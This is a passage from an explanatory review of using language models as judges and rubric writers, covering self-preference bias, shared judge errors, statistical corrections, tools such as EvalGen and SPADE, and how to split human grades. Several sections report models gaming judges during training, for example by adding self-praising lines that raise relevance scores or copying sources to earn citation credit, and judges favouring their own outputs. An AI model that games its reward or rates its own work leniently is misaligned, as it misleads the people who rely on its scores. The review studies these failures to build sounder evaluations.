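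GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, enough to change the ranking of two closely matched models. But the two Llama models and both Claude models had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, meaning they marked their own failures as passes less often than they did the failures of unrelated models.

The weak point of these results is the reference verdicts, which come from a vote of five models. If GPT-5 judges a medical answer more accurately than those models do, it may be right to mark a criterion as met when they mark it as unmet. The study would then count a correct verdict as self-preference. The study could also understate self-preference, because one of the five voters is a relative of GPT-5 and might share its preferences. Removing that model's vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67. Physicians' verdicts on even a few hundred of the disputed criteria would help show how much of the measured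 self-preference is real.

### Which criteria and judges to choose

Pombal and colleagues looked for features of the HealthBench criteria that strengthen or weaken self-preference. Several strengthened it, but none significantly weakened it.

Criteria in conversations about communication had the largest effect. They multiplied the odds of an undeserved pass by a factor about 6.5 times as large for a judge's own outputs as for others', but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same ratio was about 2 for criteria about emergency referrals and global health, and only 1.08 for criteria that penalize faults. The length of a criterion made no clear difference. Criteria that check whether an answer follows instructions seemed slightly safer than those on accuracy, but that could easily be chance.

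On IFEval, dropping the criteria with the most disagreement among judges reduced self-preference. Dropping such criteria is reasonable for rules about commas, where disagreement usually means a judge has made a mistake. It is riskier for medical advice, because judges may disagree most about the criteria that require expertise, and a rubric without them could be less biased but also less useful.

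A majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5, helped more than any choice of wording, reducing the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2. Dietz and colleagues recommend a stricter version where judges don't vote on outputs from their own family. They also suggest reserving one family for evaluation, though they warn that overlapping training data could still carry over the bias.

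### Applying criteria consistently without agreeing on them

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models apply criteria more reliably if they wrote them. In its procedure, GER-Eval, models write criteria for a task and then score outputs with them. The test used five models from 2024 and four kinds of output: replies in conversations, answers to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries.

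Siro and colleagues measured consistency by having each model score the same outputs twice, once with only the criteria and once with some scored examples added. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time with the model's own criteria and 71% of the time with human-written ones. The correlations were also slightly higher for the human criteria. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones.

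The researchers then gave criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3 to the other models. On conversations, the models' scores mostly agreed well. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria, and from 0.40 (creativity) to 0.78 (depth) for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, the correlation was below 0.2 for every criterion, including general ones such as clarity and relevance.

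Even with human-written criteria, the models' scores for biomedical summaries had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with people's. This suggests that these models couldn't judge biomedical summaries well under anyone's criteria, which is a simpler explanation than the idea that each model writes criteria in a private language, as Siro and colleagues' term "evaluation dialects" might imply. If so, rewriting the criteria wouldn't have helped much, though newer models may well do better.

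### Errors that unrelated judges share

Low agreement between judges is a warning sign, but high agreement isn't proof that they are right. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$
3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.
$$

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also wrong 20% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

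Recent judges are much closer to the second situation on the cases that matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 human-labelled pairs of an output and a criterion. One decision model was Jev, from TypeSafe. The language models were smaller, cheaper ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

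When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The researchers had expected such different designs to make different mistakes, and independent errors would have produced 50.3% agreement. With a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Each developer's more expensive model repeated the errors too.

This limits what a team can gain by sending uncertain cases to another judge. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases where it was confident and passed the rest to a language model. Even when the best cut-off was chosen using the human labels, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The approach saved a lot of money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision model.

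Some of the shared errors may be differences in scoring convention. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. On six of them, Jev and all the language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The raters had their own instructions, while the judges saw only the researchers' version of the rubric. If raters on an essay task usually gave a 4 where the rubric seemed to call for a 3, every judge that read the rubric literally would make the same "error". A few graded examples might fix that, but they wouldn't correct a false belief, such as the one about granola.

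Pombal and colleagues have cleaner evidence that judges share mistakes. They looked at IFEval criteria that all twelve models' outputs had failed. The correct verdict is always "not met", so judges that pass the same outputs are making the same errors. Agreement among five judges from different families was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, well above chance.

Averaging scores can make judges' agreement look even stronger. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges score outputs from 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72. Averaging over many outputs raises the first figure by removing noise, but it also preserves any bias the judges share. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on the same surface features, and they report that sharing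 a rubric structure was enough to recover 62% of the judges' total agreement. Two judges who follow the same rubric will therefore agree on many things even if the rubric is poor.

### What changes when a model trains on the verdicts

An undeserved pass distorts one score in a benchmark, but in training it rewards the model for an output that should have failed, and the model learns to produce more outputs like it.

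Suppose the judge always passes an output that meets a criterion and wrongly passes a share $f$ of those that don't. On average, correcting the fault raises the reward for that criterion by

$$
1 - f.
$$

With GPT-5's rate of 38% on its own code, the incentive would fall to 0.62. If the undeserved passes are random, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. If the judge always misses one particular bug, $f$ is 1 for that bug and the model has no incentive to fix it. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training stall sooner for a similar reason, but they didn't test it.

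The same problem can occur in search systems without any training. Dietz and colleagues took systems submitted to a 2024 competition and re-sorted their search results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a text is. This improved the systems according to human ratings. But when the researchers also used Umbrela to score the improved systems, twelve of them got more than 0.95 out of 1, while their scores from human ratings were between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's scores and the human ratings ranked 18% of pairs of systems differently, more than twice the share before the re-sorting.

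A judge can be good enough to improve a system but still be unfit to measure the improvement. The same should apply to a rubric that a model writes, so a team can train on the model's criteria as long as it tests the result against something else.

### Renewing criteria during training

Fixed criteria become less useful as a model improves, because the model learns both to meet them and to score well without meeting them. For example, models are known to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a judge to rate the advice as relevant. Someone who writes the rubric before training is unlikely to anticipate this.

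OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds criteria as such habits appear. Its researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on prompts with human-written rubrics. Each training step works like this:

1. The current model writes eight answers to a prompt. An earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, one from each version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
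3. A model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the current model's answers with the human criteria and the new ones together, and the scores become the reward.

The comparison instructions require o3-mini to draw every new criterion from one of the two answers, not from its own knowledge. This should prevent it from inventing requirements, but it also means the comparison can't reveal something both answers omit. If neither answer warns about insulin, only the human-written rubric can require the warning.

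The paper also gives a mathematical reason to add criteria. Assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. If $w_i$ are the weights of the missing criteria and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the error in the reward is at most

$$
\left| \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i m_i \right| \le \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} |w_i|.
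$$

The paper derives a similar bound for the error in each training update. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight shrinks the bound. But the argument assumes that new criteria belong on the true list. A criterion based on an incidental feature of two answers adds error that the bound doesn't include.

The researchers therefore needed a test that the new criteria couldn't influence. They kept aside 487 everyday prompts and 332 expert questions in science and maths, with rubrics that people had written, and used only those rubrics to score the trained models:

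| Source of the reward in training | Everyday prompts | Expert questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 55.4 | 33.6 |
| A judge's overall score, with no rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini from the prompt | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 39.2 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 41.5 |

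The new criteria raised the scores by a little over 2 points on both sets, about as much as replacing o3-mini's rubrics with human ones. Since people wrote the test rubrics independently, the new criteria must have captured something that people value.

On this test, however, criteria written by comparing answers scored only 0.3 and 0.6 points higher than criteria written from single answers. The advantage was much larger on AlpacaEval, but there a model chooses between answers, so the result may partly reflect which answers model judges tend to choose. The clearest support for comparisons comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The model got 38.1% right after training with criteria from comparisons and 33.6% with criteria from single answers, compared with 36.2% for human rubrics alone.

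### Criteria that depend on a web search

DR Tulu is a model that searches the web and writes long reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained it from Qwen3-8B without human-written rubrics for most of the prompts. Their outside anchor is a set of documents:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout.
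2. During training, the model writes several reports on a question. GPT-4.1 reads them, along with the material that the model found, and adds criteria for new strengths and new faults. One such fault was copying sources word for word to get a better score for citations.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports, and the scores become the main part of the reward.
4. The system removes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same score. It ranks the rest by how much the scores vary and keeps a fixed number from the top.

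The initial criteria can therefore require facts that the model has never mentioned. This is the main difference from OnlineRubrics, where the people who wrote the rubric supply such requirements.

The last step keeps the rubric short, but variation isn't the same as importance. If a share $p$ of the reports meets a yes/no criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is

$$
\sqrt{p(1-p)}.
$$

Suppose half the reports use headings and one in eight warns about insulin. The criterion about headings has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the one about insulin 0.33, so the criterion about headings ranks higher. If no report gives the warning, the standard deviation is 0 and the system deletes the criterion. This makes sense for a single training step because a criterion that every report fails doesn't affect how they rank against each other. But when a later report first includes the warning,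 the model gets no reward for it unless the initial criteria include it or GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again.

On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, DR Tulu scored 38.1 after learning to imitate GPT-5's research and 52.8 after the training with renewed criteria. It also improved by 6 to 16 points on three other benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics. The same training stage included separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so these gains don't show how much the renewed criteria contributed. The OnlineRubrics comparison is smaller but gives better evidence of their effect.

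In both projects, an OpenAI model wrote the criteria for a Qwen model, so neither shows what happens when a model trains on criteria that it or a related model wrote. But the model that wrote the criteria was related to the model that judged the outputs. GPT-4.1-mini could easily have accepted a false claim that GPT-4.1 had written into a criterion.

### One model in both roles

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe a further stage, in which criteria emerge from a model's behavior in training and develop along with its abilities. This is appealing because the criteria never fall behind the model, but it is hard to decide what to reward the model for when it writes them.

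If a criterion is rewarded when the model's answers meet it, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write an empty requirement, such as "the answer discusses breakfast". If a criterion is rewarded for separating answers, as in DR Tulu's ranking, a rule about headings is enough. GenRubric's reward discourages narrow rubrics, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption built into all the model's rubrics.

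These rewards depend only on the model's own answers and criteria, so they can all rise while a physician would judge the answers to be getting worse. A safer reward would use a fact that the model can't change. Rubricon's strong–weak edge, for example, compares a strong model's outputs with a weak one's. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program could adapt this measure to compare correct solutions with incorrect ones. A criterion that every solution meets would then earn nothing. The program would need to pool results over many problems so that useless criteria don't score well by luck.

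A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a criterion chosen this way might reward that reasoning. Some researchers therefore write criteria for the steps as well as the answer. The survey lists RLCER (2026) among the methods that apply yes/no criteria to a model's reasoning.

None of this works directly for the breakfast question, which has no answer key. The model's criteria would have to be checked against something else, such as a dietitian's verdicts on a sample of answers. Comparing the model's rubrics with experts' rubrics after training, as in the GenRubric study, can show that the model's standards have drifted from the experts', but by then training has already rewarded the model for meeting the drifted standards.

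## Aligning model-written criteria with human grades

A sample of human grades can also help choose the criteria and checks. A model proposes criteria and writes several checks for each, a person grades some of the outputs, and a program keeps the checks that agree best with the grades. The person only has to recognize good and bad outputs, which is easier than writing rules. Researchers call this alignment, but the program only selects from the model's checks and doesn't improve them. If all the candidates have the same flaw, as the hashtag checks did in the EvalGen study, more grades won't help.

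### How EvalGen selects assertions

EvalGen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria based on the prompt. The user edits the list and decides whether code or a judge should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions per criterion. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs as soon as it is ready and drops any that crash.
3. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down.
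4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the grades, within a limit on false failures.

Two figures measure agreement. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one assertion fails, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one assertion fails. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR:

$$
\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{FFR})}.
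$$

A check that passes every output or fails every output scores 0. But a check that decides at random, with even odds, has a coverage and an FFR of 0.5 and scores 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is about as good as guessing.

EvalGen also chooses which outputs the user grades. It gives each output a suspicion score by adding up the pass rates of the assertions that the output fails. (The paper's formula adds up the pass rates of the assertions that the output passes, but the explanation beside it clearly describes failures.) Suppose three assertions pass 95%, 90% and 20% of all outputs. An output that fails the first two scores 1.85 and is probably bad. One that fails only the third scores 0.20, which is weak evidence that it is bad because most outputs fail that assertion. EvalGen alternates between the outputs with the highest and lowest scores so that the user sees both good and bad ones.

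When the user grades only a few outputs, the choice of outputs matters. Shankar and colleagues drew ten random samples of 16 outputs for each of two tasks, and the alignment of the resulting assertions varied widely. Choosing outputs by suspicion score gave better results, although alternating between the highest and lowest scores wasn't consistently better than always taking the highest or always taking the lowest.

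A thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Suppose most bad product descriptions are too long and only a few contain links. A correct check for links catches few of the bad outputs, so a faulty link check that also mistakenly fails long descriptions may match the human grades better. Separate grades for each criterion would prevent this, but they take more work. Four of the nine participants in the user study asked for them.

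### How SPADE finds criteria without asking

EvalGen adapts its selection method from *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, fully automatic system based on the history of a prompt. Developers who see a bad output often add an instruction to the prompt. For example, one version of a prompt for film recommendations might add a 100-word limit, and another might forbid mentioning the user's race. SPADE gives each change to GPT-4, which uses it to write criteria and then writes Python functions to check them. Some of these functions call a judge.

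SPADE's criteria are indirectly informed by outputs, since many of the prompt edits it draws on respond to a failure the developer saw. These edits are a clever source of criteria because a person has already decided that the failure matters. However, they leave out failures the developer never noticed, and a new prompt has few edits.

A few edits can produce more than 50 candidate assertions, many of them redundant. SPADE looks for the smallest set that catches enough bad outputs without exceeding a limit on false failures. It must consider the set as a whole, because four assertions that each wrongly fail a different 10% of the good outputs will together fail 40% of them. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but standard optimization software can solve it at the sizes that occur here.

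The graded outputs may not include every kind of failure. If all the graded recommendations are under 200 words, a check for that limit catches nothing and looks useless. SPADE therefore keeps such a check unless another selected assertion would catch the same failures. On nine tasks with about 75 outputs each, SPADE used 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate.

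### Human-chosen criteria against automatic ones

The EvalGen paper compares the two systems on two tasks. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations and leave out personal details. In the other, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
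| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assertions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

For EvalGen's product assertions, coverage is 0.73 and 1 − FFR is 0.61, so

$$
\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times 0.73 \times 0.61}{0.73 + 0.61} \approx 0.66.
$$

EvalGen's assertions caught about 36 of the 49 bad product descriptions, and SPADE's caught about 24. Each set also failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. The researchers had wanted each set to fail at most 10% of good outputs, but had to allow 40% on this task because SPADE couldn't find a workable set otherwise.

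On the medical task, EvalGen needed fewer assertions, but both sets missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. Both scored 0.48, slightly below a coin flip, though they failed only a tenth of the good outputs and a coin flip would fail half. Neither set would be safe as the only check for personal details in medical records.

Shankar and colleagues attribute EvalGen's advantage to the human choice of criteria. SPADE wrote some assertions nobody had asked for, such as one for a neutral tone, but the type of assertion may also explain part of the gain on product descriptions. SPADE checked for negative remarks with code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a judge.

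The comparison gave each system an advantage. SPADE had grades for every output, while EvalGen selected its assertions using only 16 graded outputs per task. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had already graded every output, so they knew the common faults much better than an ordinary user would. Neither set of assertions was tested on new outputs, so we can't tell how much either one overfitted.

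With 16 grades, even a limit on false failures is hard to enforce. Suppose 8 of the 16 outputs are good and the limit is 10%. One false failure among the 8 is a rate of 12.5%, so an assertion must pass all 8 to be accepted. An assertion that wrongly fails 20% of good outputs in general still has a $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ chance of passing all 8. One that wrongly fails exactly 10%, and so meets the limit, has a 57% chance of being rejected.

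### Helping people reword vague criteria

Selection works badly if the criterion is vague. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners who used EvaluLLM, an IBM tool, to find the best model for writing news headlines. Users describe their criteria in a free-text box, and a judge compares the models' outputs in pairs. Users then pick the best outputs themselves, with the models' names hidden, and the tool shows how often the judge agrees with them.

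The practitioners found it hard to word criteria so that the judge would interpret them correctly, and sometimes hard to decide what made a headline good. They wanted templates, several rounds of revision, and suggestions from the tool for improving their criteria. One struggled because they had to write criteria before seeing any outputs. Suggestions would be useful, but a tool that rewords criteria until the judge's grades match the user's on ten headlines could easily overfit to those ten.

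In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) start from examples instead. They gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital chatbot and asked for criteria. Participants could easily spot bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them. One said "it sucks" about a reply but couldn't turn the objection into a rule. Participants also disagreed about what was good. Two saw small talk as empathy, while another thought it wasted the patient's time.

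In MetricMate, users sort outputs into groups, and a model suggests criteria that might explain the groups. The tool then splits a broad criterion into assertions and shows outputs that pass and fail each one. "Friendliness", for example, might become "uses a greeting" and "has a friendly tone". The first is easy to check, but the second is about as vague as the original, so the examples probably clarify it more than the split does. The design drew on six interviews, but these didn't test whether the finished tool leads to better criteria.

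*iRULER* includes a controlled experiment. Its tool grades a user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which asks whether the criteria suit the task, whether the performance levels are distinct, and whether the wording is descriptive. It explains each score and can produce a revised rubric. Thirty-six people each wrote two rubrics, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. The average final scores out of 100 were:

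| Feedback on the rubric | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations and revised rubrics (iRULER) | 86.3 |
| Scores on the rubric of rubrics, plus a chatbot | 79.7 |
| An overall score and comment, plus a chatbot | 78.4 |

A model gave these scores using the same rubric of rubrics as the feedback, so participants with iRULER had the most help in meeting the standard they were scored on. iRULER also came out ahead by about 6 points under a more general scoring prompt, but a model still gave those scores. Two English tutors confirmed that the model scored essays much as they did, but nobody checked its scores for rubrics.

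In a smaller test, six people used the tool to revise both a rubric and a piece of writing. Their writing scores rose by an average of 10.5 points from the first draft to the last. Because the rubric also changed, some of the rise could have come from easier criteria. Grading both drafts with the same version of the rubric would have separated the effect of better writing from that of easier criteria.

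A better test of any rewording tool is whether its changes make judges agree more with people on new outputs. This requires only some human-graded outputs that neither the user nor the tool has seen.

### Splitting the grades and freezing the rubric

A team can guard against overfitting by dividing its graded outputs into a writing set, a tuning set and a test set before anyone writes criteria from them. The author of the criteria, whether a person or a model, reads only the writing set. The team uses the tuning set to choose between assertions and adjust the judge's prompt, and uses the test set once, at the end. If the criteria are meant for many tasks, all outputs for a given task should go into the same set. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how well the criteria fit tasks the author has already seen.

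The test set should be a random sample of outputs. EvalGen's way of picking outputs helps choose between assertions, but it favors bad outputs that many assertions fail, so a test set picked that way would overestimate coverage.

Rao and Callison-Burch used a split of this kind on 1,240 student answers to college chemistry questions, with 80% for training and 10% each for tuning and testing. They gave the judge five graded answers from the training set as examples, and its accuracy on the test set rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The judge corrected 54 of its earlier verdicts but made 32 new errors. Rao and Callison-Burch don't treat this as firm evidence of an improvement, because the 819 verdicts often include several on the same student answer and so aren't independent.

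A small team with 100 graded outputs might use 30 to write the rubric, 30 to tune it and 40 to test it. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of the 40, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a serious problem but not to choose between two similar rubrics.

The author should also write and save a list of criteria before reading any outputs, to record what they wanted without the outputs' influence. The team can later grade the test set with both this list and the final one. If the final list's grades match human grades no better than the first list's do, the criteria added from the outputs have probably not helped.

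The team should freeze the rubric's criteria and weights before it opens the test set. It should also freeze the judge and the judge's prompt, because even an upgrade to the judge can shift scores. Each later change should get a version number and a written reason, so that others can tell whether it lowered the standard.

When a criterion changes, the team should reassess the old grades that depended on it, as Shankar and colleagues suggest. If the grader recorded a verdict for each criterion, they only have to regrade the outputs on the one that changed. If the test results prompted the change, the test set has become a tuning set, and the team needs new outputs for the next test.

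Finally, some test outputs should come from a model with no outputs in the writing or tuning sets. Otherwise the test may not reveal criteria that reward one model's habits instead of quality.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A judge will make mistakes even after careful tuning, but a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. For a set of assertions, sensitivity is 1 − FFR and specificity equals coverage.

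Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 54 of the 60 good outputs and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 62%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend working backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

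$$
\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60,
$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $\hat\theta$ the estimated share of good outputs.

The correction is small here, but the same judge would rate 41% of outputs as good for a model whose true rate is 30%, and 83% for a model whose true rate is 90%. It overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, which shrinks the 60-point difference between these two to 42 points.

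In practice, the team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-graded outputs, which adds uncertainty. If the judge scores $n$ outputs and people have graded $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$
\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}.
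$$

Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. In the example, a margin of 5 points either way requires about 360 human-graded outputs, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Without the judge, people could get the same precision by grading a random sample of about 370, so the judge saves almost no work.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 graded outputs are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. In that example, the judge passes 30% of bad outputs and the observed pass rate is also 30%, so the corrected rate is 0. The interval looks unusually precise because its lower half would be below 0 and is cut off.

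The formula's main advantage is that a team can reuse the grades. The formula still works if the share of good outputs differs between the graded sample and the outputs under test, as might happen when a product improves, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Often they don't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. The table shows sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a measure called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

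| Subject and judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Self-preference can't be the whole reason, because Mistral Large isn't related to either model.

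J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a low J magnifies any error in the assumed error rates. Suppose two models are both good 60% of the time, but the second model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity on its outputs is only 0.6. The judge reports 62% for the first model and 70% for the second. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 71%, which widens the false difference from 8 points to 11.

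In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction with shared error rates ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model before reusing any grades. This is particularly important when a model judges its own work, because error rates measured on other models' outputs would not reflect any self-preference.

More verdicts from the judge can't replace the human grades. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves this for judges that compare pairs of outputs. If a judge favors long answers, its choices alone can't show whether the long answers are better or the judge is biased. 48 real sets of comparisons gave no information on this, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A few trusted grades can help settle the question, and so can a test in which the evaluator controls how the answers appear, for example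 by showing the same answer with and without headings.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead makes the judge's error rates part of the estimation and lets them vary between groups of outputs. This could help when, for example, a judge is reliable on short answers but not on long ones. According to the paper, most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on informal fixes such as averaging over several prompts.

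### How many human grades a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference is more efficient than the correction formula. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a smaller set that both have graded. An improved version weights the judge's scores by how informative they are. The smaller set must be a random sample of the same model's outputs, so the team can't reuse old grades as freely.

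Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. For yes/no verdicts on randomly sampled outputs, an unbiased estimate that uses the judge can be worth at most

$$
\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}
$$

times as many human grades as the team actually has. For the judge in the 62% example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.50 and $\tau$ is about 2. With the best possible method, the team would need about 185 human grades instead of 370.

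Their main theorem shows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are good. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half, however many outputs it scores.

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 outputs are good and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 bad outputs and also 10 good ones. Half of the failures it reports are false alarms, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human grade is worth about 1.8. In the worst case, the judge passes everything, so it still agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no human grades.

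High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful a judge is. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement could overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. If we know only the agreement rate, we need it to be above 99% to be sure of correctly ranking two models that differ by 2 points.

In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving was usually below half, and often well below half on the exam questions. With yes/no verdicts, the exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

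The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task, as it often is for a single criterion. For example, checking whether an answer names the allergens is easier than writing a good answer. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

The saving also depends on how many outputs meet the criterion. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and half of the outputs meet the criterion, each human grade is worth up to 5.3 human grades without the judge. If 95% of the outputs meet it, that falls to 1.8, because the few real failures are hard to tell apart from the judge's mistakes. As a model improves, the same judge saves a smaller share of the human grades needed to measure it.

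## Which checks to leave to a model, with or without an expert

An expert rarely has time to check everything, so the team has to decide which checks it can leave to a model or a program and save the expert's time for the rest. If there is no expert, the same decision determines what the team can honestly claim about its results.

### Four tests for a routine check

Szymanski and colleagues recommend models for "lower-level tasks", such as ensuring that an output meets the requirements in the prompt, but don't say exactly where those tasks end. One way to draw the line is to call a check routine if it passes four tests:

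1. The task states the requirement.
2. A reader can recognize a pass from the output, without looking anything up.
3. Recognizing a pass takes no specialist knowledge.
4. A wrong verdict costs little.

If the task doesn't state the requirement, or if the requirement involves specialist knowledge, an expert should probably write the criterion, though a model may be able to apply it afterwards. If the output alone doesn't show whether the criterion is met, the judge needs other evidence, such as a food label. The more serious a mistake would be, the more verdicts a person should recheck.

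A requirement in the prompt shouldn't count if the request itself is mistaken, as with the RubricBench user who wanted a short program to handle every possible database query.

There is some evidence that model judges do better when a pass is easy to verify. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, a more verifiable rubric, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 correlation among people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation among people.

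### Ten checks, sorted

Most of these checks come from the study with dietitians and teachers or build on its prompts:

| Check | Task states it | Output shows it | No specialist knowledge | Mistake costs little | Who or what should do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer stays under the prompt's 200-word limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | Code |
| The answer suggests a substitute for the cereal | yes | yes | yes | yes | Judge |
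| The answer says something about allergens | yes | yes | yes | yes | Judge |
| The hint doesn't give away the solution | yes | yes | yes | yes | Judge |
| The allergens listed are the right ones | yes | no | yes | no | Judge with the food label, and a person for a sample |
| The assistant booked the flight | yes | no | yes | no | Code that queries the booking system |
| Any substitute has less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar | no | if it gives the figure | no | no | Expert sets the limit, code applies it |
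| The explanation suits a student in the year the prompt gives | yes | yes | no | yes | Teacher |
| The answer advises against harmful diets | no | no | no | no | Dietitian |
| The answer recommends none of the diets on a dietitian's list | no | yes | yes | no | Dietitian writes the list, judge applies it |

"Advises against harmful diets" is a less routine check than it looks, though it sounds like common sense and a model wrote it without help. The man who asked for a weight-loss diet didn't mention harmful ones, and an answer can warn against "fad diets" in one sentence and recommend carb cycling in the next. Most readers wouldn't notice the contradiction, and a mistake could harm someone.

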